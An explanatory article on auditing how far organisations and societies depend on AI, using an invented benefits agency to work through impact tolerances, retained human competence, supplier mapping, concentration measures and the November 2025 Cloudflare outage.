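# Auditing how far a society depends on AI and what people can still do without it

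## What a dependency audit is and the terms it uses

A dependency audit examines how badly something people need, such as benefit payments or medical diagnosis, would suffer if the artificial intelligence that helps produce it failed, disappeared or had to be overruled. The auditor tries to find out how much of the work would still get done, how well, and how long people could tolerate the difference. An audit can cover one office or a whole profession, and an auditor can combine enough of them to learn something about a whole country.

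An invented claims agency illustrates the arithmetic. Its 400 caseworkers decide 10,000 benefit claims a week, or 25 each. An AI system reads each file, checks the evidence against the rules and drafts a decision. A caseworker then reads the draft, sometimes changes it, and signs it. Claimants hear back on time and few win appeals. Nobody in the office has worked a week without the system since it was introduced. A competent caseworker can decide 10 claims a week unaided, but the managers don't know how many of the 400 can still do that.

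They cannot find out from their monthly figures, which cover claims decided, days waited and appeals lost, all with the AI switched on. Dependence is the difference between output with the AI and output without it, and the agency has only observed the first. If all 400 caseworkers are still competent, the agency could decide 4,000 claims a week unaided, and losing the AI would reduce its output by 60%. If only 100 are competent and the rest could decide nothing, output would fall to 1,000, a loss of 90%. The monthly figures would be the same in both cases as long as the AI stayed on. Records from before the AI don't show which case is true either, because they describe people who have since left or have gone years without practice.

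Performance figures can even improve while the ability behind them declines. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, describes an engineering example in which an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so "camouflages" it until the trend is beyond control. *Dependency Audit*, an entry in the You On AI Field Guide, a book's companion site, applies a similar idea to a person whose tool makes up for a missing skill so smoothly that normal operational metrics don't reveal the gap. To measure what people can still do without AI, somebody has to take it away or simulate taking it away.

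### The terms

A function is a result that people depend on, whoever or whatever produces it. Deciding benefit claims is a function, and it was one when clerks did it with paper files. A system is a particular piece of technology used to carry out a function, such as a model that drafts decisions for a benefits agency. The audit starts from functions because a system can fail without harming anybody if something else does the job in time.

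Reliance means using AI output to do a task, whether or not one could do the task without it. A caseworker who has the AI add up a claimant's payslips relies on it, even if she could add them up herself. Dependence is the output or quality that a function would lose over a stated time if the AI were unavailable. For example, the agency would lose 6,000 decisions in a week without the AI, even if every caseworker were competent. A hospital that consults an AI about one rare poison a year relies on it very little, but still depends on it if nobody there could treat the patient without it.

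The loss depends heavily on the stated time. With all 400 caseworkers competent and no backlog at the start, one day without the AI leaves 1,200 claims undecided, and four weeks leave 24,000. The agency has judged that claimants can bear a backlog of at most 20,000. This limit is its impact tolerance, the greatest disruption to a function that somebody has judged bearable, fixed before the test so that nobody can change it afterwards to suit the result. The agency is well within its limit after one day but exceeds it during the fourth week. The fallback is whatever arrangement takes over in the meantime, which here is caseworkers deciding claims by hand. The backlog doesn't measure the whole loss, because caseworkers could keep it down by approving every claim and so make wrong decisions.

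Supplier dependence is dependence on one provider or model, which a rival AI could relieve. If a benefits agency's provider went bankrupt on a Friday and another firm's model could draft decisions from Monday, the agency would lose only a weekend. Category dependence is dependence on having any AI at all, which only people or simpler tools could relieve. If a court ruled that no AI may draft benefit decisions, a contract with a second provider would not help. Even supplier dependence can be harder to relieve than a contract suggests. In a 2019 Bank of England speech, *Operational resilience a progress report*, Nick Strange pointed out that individual firms may plan for emergencies without fully knowing whether common resources will be available. Ten agencies may each plan to switch to the same rival provider, which may not have the capacity to serve them all.

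Unaided performance is how well people do the task with the AI switched off. A competent caseworker, for example, decides 10 claims a week unaided. Retained competence is the unaided performance that a whole workforce can still deliver, which depends on both its skill and its size. A hundred caseworkers as good as any in the agency's history can still decide only 1,000 claims a week, so a workforce of excellent people can have very poor retained competence if it is too small.

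Medicine has supplied terms for two ways a skill can go missing. Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a person once had. For example, a caseworker who used to assess disability evidence herself may find that she no longer can after three years of signing AI drafts. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because AI did the practice tasks, as with a colleague who joined last year and has never assessed any evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the two terms together, along with mis-skilling, in which people learn a distorted skill by absorbing the AI's errors. The article also notes that expertise is uneven, which auditors could easily miss. A clinician with long general experience may have no mental pattern for one particular presentation. Similarly, a caseworker with twenty years' experience can be a novice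 at a type of claim that Parliament created after the AI came in.

The distinction between deskilling and never-skilling affects how an auditor tests for each, as well as the remedy. An auditor can detect deskilling by comparing a person's results with her own earlier ones. A never-skilled newcomer has no earlier results, so the auditor has to compare him with someone who trained before the AI arrived.

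### The AI may fail or be withdrawn

There are three reasons to audit dependence on AI, and the most obvious is that the AI may one day be unavailable. British financial regulators worked out how to prepare for this kind of loss before AI was much of a concern. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018) asked boards to assume that individual systems will fail and to concentrate on whether the service continues. The regulators noted that firms might be choosing which computers to replace by age or cost, which may have little to do with what customers would lose if those computers failed.

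The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, turned the idea into detailed expectations in *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021). A firm lists its important services and sets an impact tolerance for each, which always includes a length of time. It maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, then tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set the tolerance, an instruction that carries over especially well to AI. The claims agency only has to ask what happens if the AI is gone, without forecasting whether its provider will go bankrupt, suffer a cyber-attack or raise its prices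 tenfold.

There are many plausible scenarios. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) lists outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare among the 2025 disruptions that firms should consider in their testing. An AI system that runs in one of those companies' data centres may fail when the company has an outage. Governments can also interrupt supply. For example, the Agile Business Consortium's *AI Can't Be Agile for You* opens its warning about over-reliance with 19 days in June 2026 that followed a US export measure.

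The financial approach has a gap when applied to AI. A bank may stay within its tolerance by switching to a standby data centre, even if no clerk can do the work by hand. This deals with a broken machine but does not reduce category dependence. The scoping review *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* warns that workers who have lost practice may be too poorly prepared to take over when an AI fails. A map that records 400 caseworkers as an available resource will not show whether they could take over.

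### People have to be able to correct it

An AI that is always available can still be wrong, and then somebody has to notice. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic argument that automation undermines the people it leaves in charge. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also need knowledge of the process, which people acquire by using it and seeing the results, and hardly at all in a classroom. And they need to know what the plant is doing at that moment, which manual operators used to learn by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

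Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. A more basic problem is that the owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check its decisions. At best he can judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

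Only some of this applies to office work. A benefit claim can wait until tomorrow, unlike a reactor fault, and Bainbridge remarked that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the part about knowledge applies very well. A caseworker who has never weighed conflicting medical reports has little basis for recognising that a fluent draft weighs them wrongly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, similarly argues that trainees who learn to measure only with AI may never gain the unaided competence they need to recognise its mistakes. The review also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, and that the worry rests on theory and on studies of other kinds of imaging.

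A second AI could check the first and would probably catch many errors. But somebody still has to decide between them when they disagree, and if both make the same mistake, nobody will be checking for it, so Bainbridge's question about the alarm also applies to the second AI.

### A society may want to change its mind

The third reason concerns whole societies and is the most speculative. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any AI seizing power. They say that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, both because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without people. Treasuries need taxpayers, armies need soldiers who might refuse an order, and offices need clerks who use their discretion. If AI replaces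 these people, they lose the influence that came from being needed, and their influence through voting and buying weakens too. Competition drives the replacement, since a firm or state that keeps people in the work may lose to one that doesn't.

We also can't count on one institution to rescue another. If a government taxes AI profits to support the people whom AI has put out of work, they have an income again, but they depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-rich states as a precedent for how such governments treat citizens. They expect the ordinary indicators to look healthy through much of this, with growing output and efficient public services. The claims agency's monthly report had the same problem on a smaller scale. By the time people wanted to change course, the usual ways of doing so might no longer work.

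This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and no one has observed the endpoint. Its subject is also slightly different from dependence, because Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, while a dependency audit measures how much people need the AI. A country could keep thousands of caseworkers able to decide claims by hand and still have a government indifferent to claimants. But if the government found its benefits system unjust, it could shut the system down and have those caseworkers decide the claims. Without them, it would have to choose between continuing the injustice and leaving claimants' rent unpaid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement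 and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An auditor can test whether the options for replacement are real.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence: AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of widely consumed content that people still create, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether humans can follow it. In the terms above, most of these measure reliance, because they track what AI does today rather than what would happen without it. They also list as an open research question how to tell helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence. A withdrawal test answers at least part of that question, but it can't settle whether dependence is bad, which people disagree about.

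### The steps of an audit

No official standard appears to exist under the name "dependency audit". The You On AI Field Guide uses the name more narrowly, for periodically testing one person without AI and comparing the result with their ability before they adopted the tool or with a matched peer's. Four hundred such tests would not amount to an audit of the claims agency, because they would leave out the files, the rules and the queue. Auditors therefore have to assemble the method from older practices. The first three steps in the list below closely follow the PRA's sequence for banks. The remaining steps add tests of people, based on Bainbridge's argument, and the wider view that Kulveit and colleagues take.

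1. Choose the functions, break each into steps and fix its impact tolerance.
2. Find where AI does or shapes each step, and which suppliers several functions share.
3. Take the AI away, on paper, in a simulation or for real, and measure the loss until the function recovers or exceeds its tolerance.
4. Test what people can do unaided, newcomers as well as veterans.
5. Examine the judgement of those who sign AI-drafted decisions, partly by a seeded-error test, which places known wrong outputs among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them, and examine how people deliberate and settle disputes.
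6. Calculate how many competent people the fallback needs, and how much practice will keep them competent.
7. Combine the results across functions, allowing for shared suppliers and for reserves that count the same people twice.
8. Reach a finding, and state how confident the auditor is in it and who paid for the audit.

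## Choosing functions and breaking them into steps

An audit that begins by listing an organisation's AI systems and testing each one can miss some of the ways the organisation depends on AI. At the invented claims agency, the list might include only the system that reads files and drafts decisions. But a caseworker may also paste difficult medical letters into a chatbot on her own phone without telling her manager. The contractor that scans the agency's post may use AI to sort it, although the contract mentions only scanning. Other tools, such as those that translate letters or book appointments, may each seem too minor to list, but claims would pile up if they all failed together.

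A list of systems also doesn't reliably show who decides. The agency's records describe its AI as a drafting tool and name the caseworker as the decision-maker, which was accurate when she read the whole file. If she now reads only the draft before signing, the AI chooses which evidence matters, but its entry in the list hasn't changed. An auditor therefore does better to start from what claimants need, which is a correct decision in reasonable time, and work backwards to whatever helps produce it.

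The US government had similar trouble when it tried to protect its infrastructure by listing assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts how a Department of Homeland Security database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The department's inspector general found many entries of unclear importance and no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets. Congress then demanded stricter quality control. A separate priority list had 1,404 entries by May 2021, but officials and other users still told government auditors that it was of little use. Meanwhile, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had drawn up a list of 55 national critical functions. CISA explained in 2019 that older programmes had looked at assets and organisations rather than at systems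 and functions.

Some of the trouble came from careless data collection, which better instructions might have fixed. US policy still uses lists of assets alongside functions, and a dependency auditor will also need a list of AI systems once she knows which functions she is examining.

### System audits and function audits

Most AI audits examine the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that such audits aim to assess an AI's ethics, fairness, transparency, accountability, security and performance. The EU's AI Act adds legal duties to manage risks, govern data and keep technical documents and logs. At the claims agency, a system auditor would test whether the drafts apply the rules correctly, whether they treat some groups of claimants worse than others, whether an outsider could tamper with them, and whether the agency keeps the records the law requires. A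 function auditor would find out how many claims the agency could decide without the AI, who would decide them, and how long they could keep going.

The agency could pass the first audit and fail the second. Suppose the drafts are accurate and fair, the system is secure and the paperwork is complete, but only 100 of the 400 caseworkers can still decide a claim unaided. If the AI becomes unavailable, the backlog grows by 9,000 claims a week and passes the limit of 20,000 in the third week.

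*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service to more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. No test of Claude's accuracy or fairness would have revealed this risk. If a rival model could have done the same work, this was supplier dependence, and a contract with a second supplier might have been enough to protect the firm.

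Some auditors look beyond the model. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that examine how an AI fits with other components and its surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also cite an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) comes closer to measuring dependence with what it calls operational audits, which include checks on how reliably a service stays up. But uptime measures how often the AI fails, and the agency also needs to know what it would lose each time. The paper's term "functional audit" is confusing here because it means a check on whether an AI still performs as intended after deployment. A manager who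 has bought such an audit may know nothing about dependence.

The two kinds of audit don't replace each other. Knowing that caseworkers could take over in an emergency does little to help claimants who receive biased decisions all year.

### Choosing and ranking the functions

A government auditor can start from official lists. CISA's *National Critical Functions* includes entries such as "Generate Electricity", "Supply Water" and "Provide Medical Care". CISA counts a function as critical if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. Including corruption and dysfunction is useful for auditing AI, because a benefits system that keeps issuing wrong decisions can do as much damage as one that stops. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations cover essential services in sectors such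 as energy, transport, health and drinking water.

These lists are strongest on physical and digital networks, so the auditor has to add functions that consist mostly of people's judgement. The main candidates are adjudication, public deliberation and the training of professionals. The US list touches on all three under "Enforce Law", "Preserve Constitutional Rights", "Conduct Elections" and "Educate and Train", but these headings are too broad for an audit. For example, officials could count every vote correctly even if few citizens could follow the campaign arguments without an AI to explain them. Training needs its own entry because it supplies the people who can perform the other functions without AI. If this year's trainee radiologists never learn to read a scan unaided, hospitals may have nobody to take over from the AI once today's specialists retire.

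The next step is to rank the functions by how much harm their loss would do and how quickly. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the rules for British financial firms, lists factors that carry over well to other fields, including how many people use a service, how vulnerable they are, how soon they need it, whether they can get it elsewhere, and what else might fail as a result. Losing ambulance dispatch could kill people within minutes, while losing the claims agency would take weeks to do serious damage. But the agency's claimants have little money to fall back on and can't get a decision elsewhere.

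Harm and speed need separate scores, because a ranking by speed alone would put professional training near the bottom. A year of bad training harms few patients immediately but could take many years to put right. The speed score still helps the auditor decide what sort of fallback to look for. Ambulance dispatch needs people already at their desks who can take over, while the claims agency might have time to call back former staff.

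Auditors should not leave out a function just because help seems to be available. When the FCA reviewed firms' preparations for its March 2025 deadline, it found that some had excluded services because competitors could look after the customers. It told firms to identify important services without considering how well they could respond or recover. Similarly, the claims agency belongs on the list even if its managers expect to switch to a rival model within a weekend, because the audit still has to establish whether they could.

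### Setting the impact tolerance

Firms must set an impact tolerance for each "important business service". The FCA defines this as a service to clients that, if disrupted, could cause them intolerable harm or put the financial system at risk. The PRA's definition covers risks to the firm's soundness, to insurance policyholders and to financial stability. Payroll doesn't qualify under either, because no one outside the firm uses it. But a firm must still include payroll in its map if an important service can't run without it.

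One service can therefore have two tolerances. In the PRA's example, a firm looks after securities for asset managers. After six hours of disruption, customers may be harmed because they can't settle trades, and after eight hours, the damage to the firm's reputation threatens its soundness. A public benefits agency won't lose its claimants to a rival, so harm to claimants should determine its tolerance.

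The PRA suggests one way to find the limit. Managers assume that the service has stopped for a certain time, judge the harm, and then consider longer and longer stoppages until the harm becomes unacceptable. At the claims agency they might ask when claimants would fall behind on rent, and when landlords would start to evict them. Welfare advisers probably know more about this than the managers. Managers should record their reasoning before the test, because the FCA found that firms often gave little explanation of where harm became intolerable.

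A limit of 20,000 waiting claims also doesn't include a length of time, which the PRA requires. Clearing 20,000 claims takes two weeks with the AI back on, five weeks with 400 competent caseworkers deciding by hand, and 20 weeks with 100. Because the same backlog can mean very different waits for the claimant at the end of the queue, the agency should also set a longest acceptable wait.

The limit also has to hold at busy times. If factory closures brought in another 2,000 claims a week, even 400 competent caseworkers would reach the limit halfway through the third week instead of in the fourth.

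Getting the AI back doesn't end the disruption, because people still have to process the work that has piled up. The FCA warns firms about this when it distinguishes an impact tolerance from a recovery time. If the agency's AI returned after three weeks with 18,000 claims waiting, the agency would have stayed within its limit. But 10,000 new claims arrive each week and its caseworkers decide 10,000, so the backlog wouldn't shrink. If overtime produced 1,000 extra decisions a week, clearing it would take 18 weeks. A second outage of two days early in that period would take the agency over the limit.

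Quality needs a limit as well, since the PRA treats a service that continues without sufficient integrity as outside its tolerance. But the FCA lets firms resume a degraded service if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The agency might make a provisional payment to everyone who is waiting, which could prevent evictions even though some payments would be wrong. Its managers should decide in advance whether a claim with a provisional payment still counts towards the 20,000.

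### The claims agency step by step

Once a function has a tolerance, the auditor breaks it into steps. The PRA expects firms to trace the whole chain of activities behind a service, including work by departments that customers never see. In its example, a trade can't go ahead until the risk management department clears it, so the clearance belongs in the chain even though the rest of the department's work doesn't.

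The claims agency's chain has five steps. At each one, the auditor records who proposes, who decides and who checks, preferably after watching people work, because job descriptions may have been written before the agency started using AI.

| Step | Who proposes | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The claimant, who sends a form and evidence | The AI, which sorts the claim and flags missing papers | Nobody routinely |
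| Evidence summary | The AI, which picks out the evidence that bears on the rules | The AI, unless a caseworker opens the file | The caseworker, if she opens the file |
| Draft decision | The AI, which drafts an outcome and reasons | Nobody yet | The caseworker, who reads the draft |
| Signature | The AI, through its draft | The caseworker, who signs the draft or changes it | Nobody, unless the claimant appeals |
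| Appeal | The claimant, who asks for a different outcome | An appeal panel | A court, in rare cases |

The table shows that the caseworker's decision and the appeal panel's review both depend on the AI's evidence summary, which nobody routinely checks. The agency's organisation chart would show only that the caseworker decides and the panel corrects her mistakes. If the AI leaves a psychiatrist's letter out of the summary, the draft will give sensible reasons for refusing the claim, and the caseworker will have no cause to doubt them unless she opens the file. If the panel works from the same summary, it may repeat the mistake unless the claimant knows that the letter matters and mentions it.

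The auditor then asks who would do each step without the AI and how many such people there are. This is easy to leave out. Covington's *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of FCA findings from March 2026, reports that some firms' maps were still too focused on IT. Such a map would show the agency's servers and network connections but not whether anyone could still sort the claims by hand. If clerks could sort only 3,000 claims a week, 400 competent caseworkers would decide at most 3,000, although they have time for 4,000. The auditor should also check whether managers measured the figure of 10 unaided claims a week per caseworker with files that the AI had already sorted. If so, the figure may be too high for an outage that also stops intake.

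### Functions drawn too widely or too narrowly

The audit depends on where the auditor draws the boundary of each function, and people given the same instructions may draw it very differently. In the US asset database, San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations individually. British regulators ask for a level of detail between these two. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) treats access to an online mortgage account and telephone mortgage banking as two separate services, and rejects "the provision of mortgages" because it is a collection of services.

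Defining a function too broadly can hide a serious loss. Suppose the claims agency belongs to a ministry that also pays a million pensions a week with ordinary software, and the auditor chooses "running the welfare system" as the function. Without the AI, the ministry would make 6,000 fewer claim decisions a week even if every caseworker were competent, but that is less than 1% of everything it does. The auditor would report a minor disruption while thousands of people waited for money to live on. A single tolerance also couldn't suit both groups, because a pensioner who misses a payment and a new claimant who waits for a decision come to harm at different speeds.

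Defining functions too narrowly can also hide a loss, because the same people may have to cover several steps at once. A caseworker who works 40 hours a week spends 1.6 hours on each claim with the AI and 4 hours without it. Suppose half of the extra 2.4 hours goes to writing the evidence summary by hand and half to drafting the decision. An auditor who treats these steps as separate functions would test the loss of one at a time. In each test, a caseworker would decide about 14 claims a week, and all 400 caseworkers about 5,700. The backlog after four weeks would be about 17,000, so both steps would pass. But the same AI does both steps, and if it fails, the backlog after four weeks is 24,000.

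The PRA's requirement that a service deliver a specific outcome to an identifiable outside user helps to avoid both mistakes. Nobody outside the agency is waiting for an evidence summary, and "the welfare system" serves too many kinds of user to have one specific outcome. Deciding a claim fits well, because a claimant is waiting for the decision. She also needs a way to challenge the decision if it is wrong, so the map includes appeals. Without that step, caseworkers who rushed through claims by hand would look productive even as their mistakes created a backlog of appeals.

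## Finding where AI is used and which suppliers are shared

After breaking a function into steps, the auditor has to find the AI used in each one, including tools that managers don't know about, such as the chatbot on a caseworker's phone at the invented claims agency. No single record would show every tool, so she has to combine several.

### Records of AI use

Public registers are the easiest place to start. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, although intelligence agencies are exempt. British government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them. An entry usually gives a tool's purpose and often its supplier. But a tool gets an entry only if somebody knows about it and thinks of it as AI. The British standard might not require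 an entry for a tool that sorts a department's internal messages, even if the department would struggle without it.

Inventories are hard to combine when firms define terms differently. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, draws on an early 2025 survey of the board's members. The members reported that when firms buy a model and then modify it, some label it "third-party" and others "internally developed". Adding up their inventories would therefore underestimate how far the firms depend on outside suppliers.

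Contract registers are better evidence of shared suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms in the EU keep a register of which technology supplier supports each function and, for the most important functions, which subcontractors the supplier uses. But a contract for document software may not mention an AI feature the supplier added later, and a free chatbot has no contract to register. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract. For example, a bank can download an open-weight model (one whose learned parameters are published) and run it on its own computers. Where no register exists, a large customer can demand the information, as the Pentagon did when it ordered contractors to report their reliance.

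A staff survey is the most likely way to find the chatbot on the caseworker's phone. She may not admit to using it if the agency forbids it, so the survey should be anonymous, and it may help to ask how she gets through a long medical letter before asking about AI. She also can't report AI she doesn't know about. Financial authorities told the Financial Stability Board that voluntary surveys attract unrepresentative respondents, and several recommended asking only a few valuable questions. One authority credited its very high response rate to simple questions and a form that people with little to report could finish easily.

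Network logs show which of the agency's computers connect to known AI services, when and how often, without depending on anyone's honesty. They miss AI use on personal phones and requests that a vendor's server sends to a model on the agency's behalf. Bills show how much the agency uses each paid service, but the amount is a poor guide to importance. Sorting the post may cost less than generating pictures for the staff newsletter, even though it matters more.

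AI companies have the most detailed evidence of where AI is used, because they process the requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies that sort samples of conversations by task. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, lists conversation data as an emerging avenue for research. A company could learn from such data that thousands of people ask its chatbot to interpret medical letters. It couldn't learn whether those people could understand the letters on their own, and it would have no data on people who use a rival's chatbot.

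The auditor learns most where two kinds of evidence disagree. If 40 caseworkers say they use a chatbot but the logs show connections to it from 300 computers, she should find out why the other 260 are connecting before she draws any map.

### How the wording of a question changes the count

National surveys of AI use have a similar problem. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau's business survey asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used it only to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. By late 2025, about 10% of firms were answering yes. In November the bureau asked instead about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%, according to a Federal Reserve staff note (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports a figure of 17% after the change and attributes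 the jump to the new wording.

Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that the figure was 22% by the end of July 2026. On the same question, AI use had risen by about four percentage points. Comparing the 22% with the previous autumn's 10%, which came from a different question, would wrongly suggest that use had more than doubled in under a year.

Even the broader question may miss a lot. The main European survey lists eight specific AI technologies, and the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the American figure for early 2025, about 7%, and estimated 34%, twice what the new question found. The gap may be because a list reminds people of tools they had forgotten. But the same calculation with October's 10% would give 45%, so perhaps the European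 ratio doesn't hold in the United States.

Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they count firms or people, so the following figures could all be correct. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to 32%. Large firms use AI more. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it. TechInformed's summary of the Federal Reserve's note says that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

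### Why adoption is not dependence

None of these figures measures dependence. Tran reports that in a February 2026 Census Bureau survey, about half of the firms that used AI appeared not to use it for any specified task. Such a firm might lose almost nothing if the AI disappeared, but it counts as one adopter, just as the claims agency would.

The loss of AI can also harm an organisation that doesn't use it. A charity that advises claimants might truthfully answer no to the Census question, but its clients would still go without money if losing AI stopped the agency from deciding claims.

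Measures of "exposure" rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, so they are even weaker evidence of dependence. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise them for assessing whether automation is feasible while ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether it happens. A high score for clerical work doesn't show that clerks use AI, let alone that they couldn't do their jobs without it.

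Some financial authorities ask firms which of their AI uses matter most. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, firms gave a rating of "highly material" to about 16% of the AI uses that outside suppliers had implemented. These ratings are the firms' own judgements, and the Financial Stability Board warns that surveys alone may not be enough to assess how critical a service is. The ratings can still help an auditor decide which uses to test first.

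### Tracing suppliers through the layers

After finding a tool, the auditor needs to know what it runs on. The claims agency buys its drafting software from an application vendor. The vendor sends each file to a model that another company developed, and that model runs on specialised chips in a cloud company's data centre. The Financial Stability Board adds training data as a fifth layer. Training data matters less for outages, because a trained model can keep running without it, but models trained on the same data may share the same mistakes.

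The Financial Stability Board considers chips the most concentrated layer. But losing a chip supplier would harm the agency more slowly than losing a cloud provider, because chips already in a data centre keep working. A shortage would cause problems mainly when many customers needed spare capacity at once, for instance after a rival model failed.

One company may also supply several layers. If a cloud company also develops the model and sells the application, the agency could replace the application and still depend on that company for the model and the cloud. If the agency ran an open-weight model on its own computers, its daily operations would no longer depend on the model's developer or the cloud, but it would need staff who could keep the model working.

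The names in the vendor's documents may not identify the model. After the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, the National Law Review published advice suggesting that companies check model names, aliases, routing logic and fallback behaviour to find out whether they used either one. An alias is a name such as "latest", which the provider can later point to a different model. Routing software chooses a model for each request, perhaps sending simple claims to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. A fallback setting switches to another model when the first doesn't respond. The agency could therefore use three models in one morning while its records mentioned only one.

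Software that nobody bought as AI may also call a model. The agency's letter-writing program might send each letter to a model for translation, and an appointment tool might use another model to read replies. The law firm's advice covers internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes data to a model. The firm also warns that a vendor might access the model through a managed service or a secondary platform, so the auditor has to question the vendor's suppliers too.

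Even a complete map goes out of date. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology firms and universities noted that firms may have little control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. An auditor should date every entry and ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to announce a change of model.

### Measuring how concentrated the suppliers are

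Once several organisations have traced their suppliers, an auditor can measure how much they rely on the same ones. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The auditor squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so a single supplier with 100% produces the maximum score of 10,000, while a hundred suppliers with 1% each produce a score of 100.

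In a hypothetical example, ten government agencies use five application vendors, with two agencies per vendor. Four of the vendors use the same model, the fifth uses a different one, and both models run on the same cloud.

| Layer | Shares of the ten agencies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application vendor | Five vendors with 20% each | 5 × 20² | 2,000 |
| Model | One with 80%, another with 20% | 80² + 20² | 6,800 |
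| Cloud | One with 100% | 100² | 10,000 |

Losing the cloud would affect all ten agencies, and losing the main model would affect eight. Losing one vendor would affect only two, so an official who looked only at the vendors would think the agencies had spread their risk well.

Counting every agency equally can also mislead. Suppose the two agencies on the second model make 60% of all the decisions. That model then supports most of them, even though it seemed less important when agencies were counted equally. Weighted by decisions, the model layer scores 60² + 40², or 5,200.

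The index also doesn't measure how easily customers could switch suppliers. A score of 10,000 for the cloud would matter much less if the agencies could move to another provider within a day, so the Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities also estimate the cost and time of switching. A low score, such as the 1,000 that ten agencies with entirely separate suppliers would get at every layer, does not rule out category dependence.

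### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a single fault at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects about 20% of the world's websites, disrupted AI services from competing developers. It affected OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video application Sora, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly had problems too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Bloomberg's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) also lists the social network X and a New Jersey transport operator among the sites that users couldn't reach.

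*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) is the company's own account of the failure. Engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. As a result, a routine query began to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare regularly sends to every machine in its network. Software on those machines failed because the file was now larger than the software allowed. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked normally by 17:06.

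The file was an input to a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. Some website owners who would have told a surveyor that they used no AI lost their sites because of this file.

Cloudflare would also be missing from a map that covered only vendors, models, clouds and chips. To find such companies, the auditor has to follow a request from the caseworker's screen to the model and back, listing everything it passes through. An agency with contracts for both ChatGPT and Claude might have lost both that day, although an agency that reached a model by another route might have kept working.

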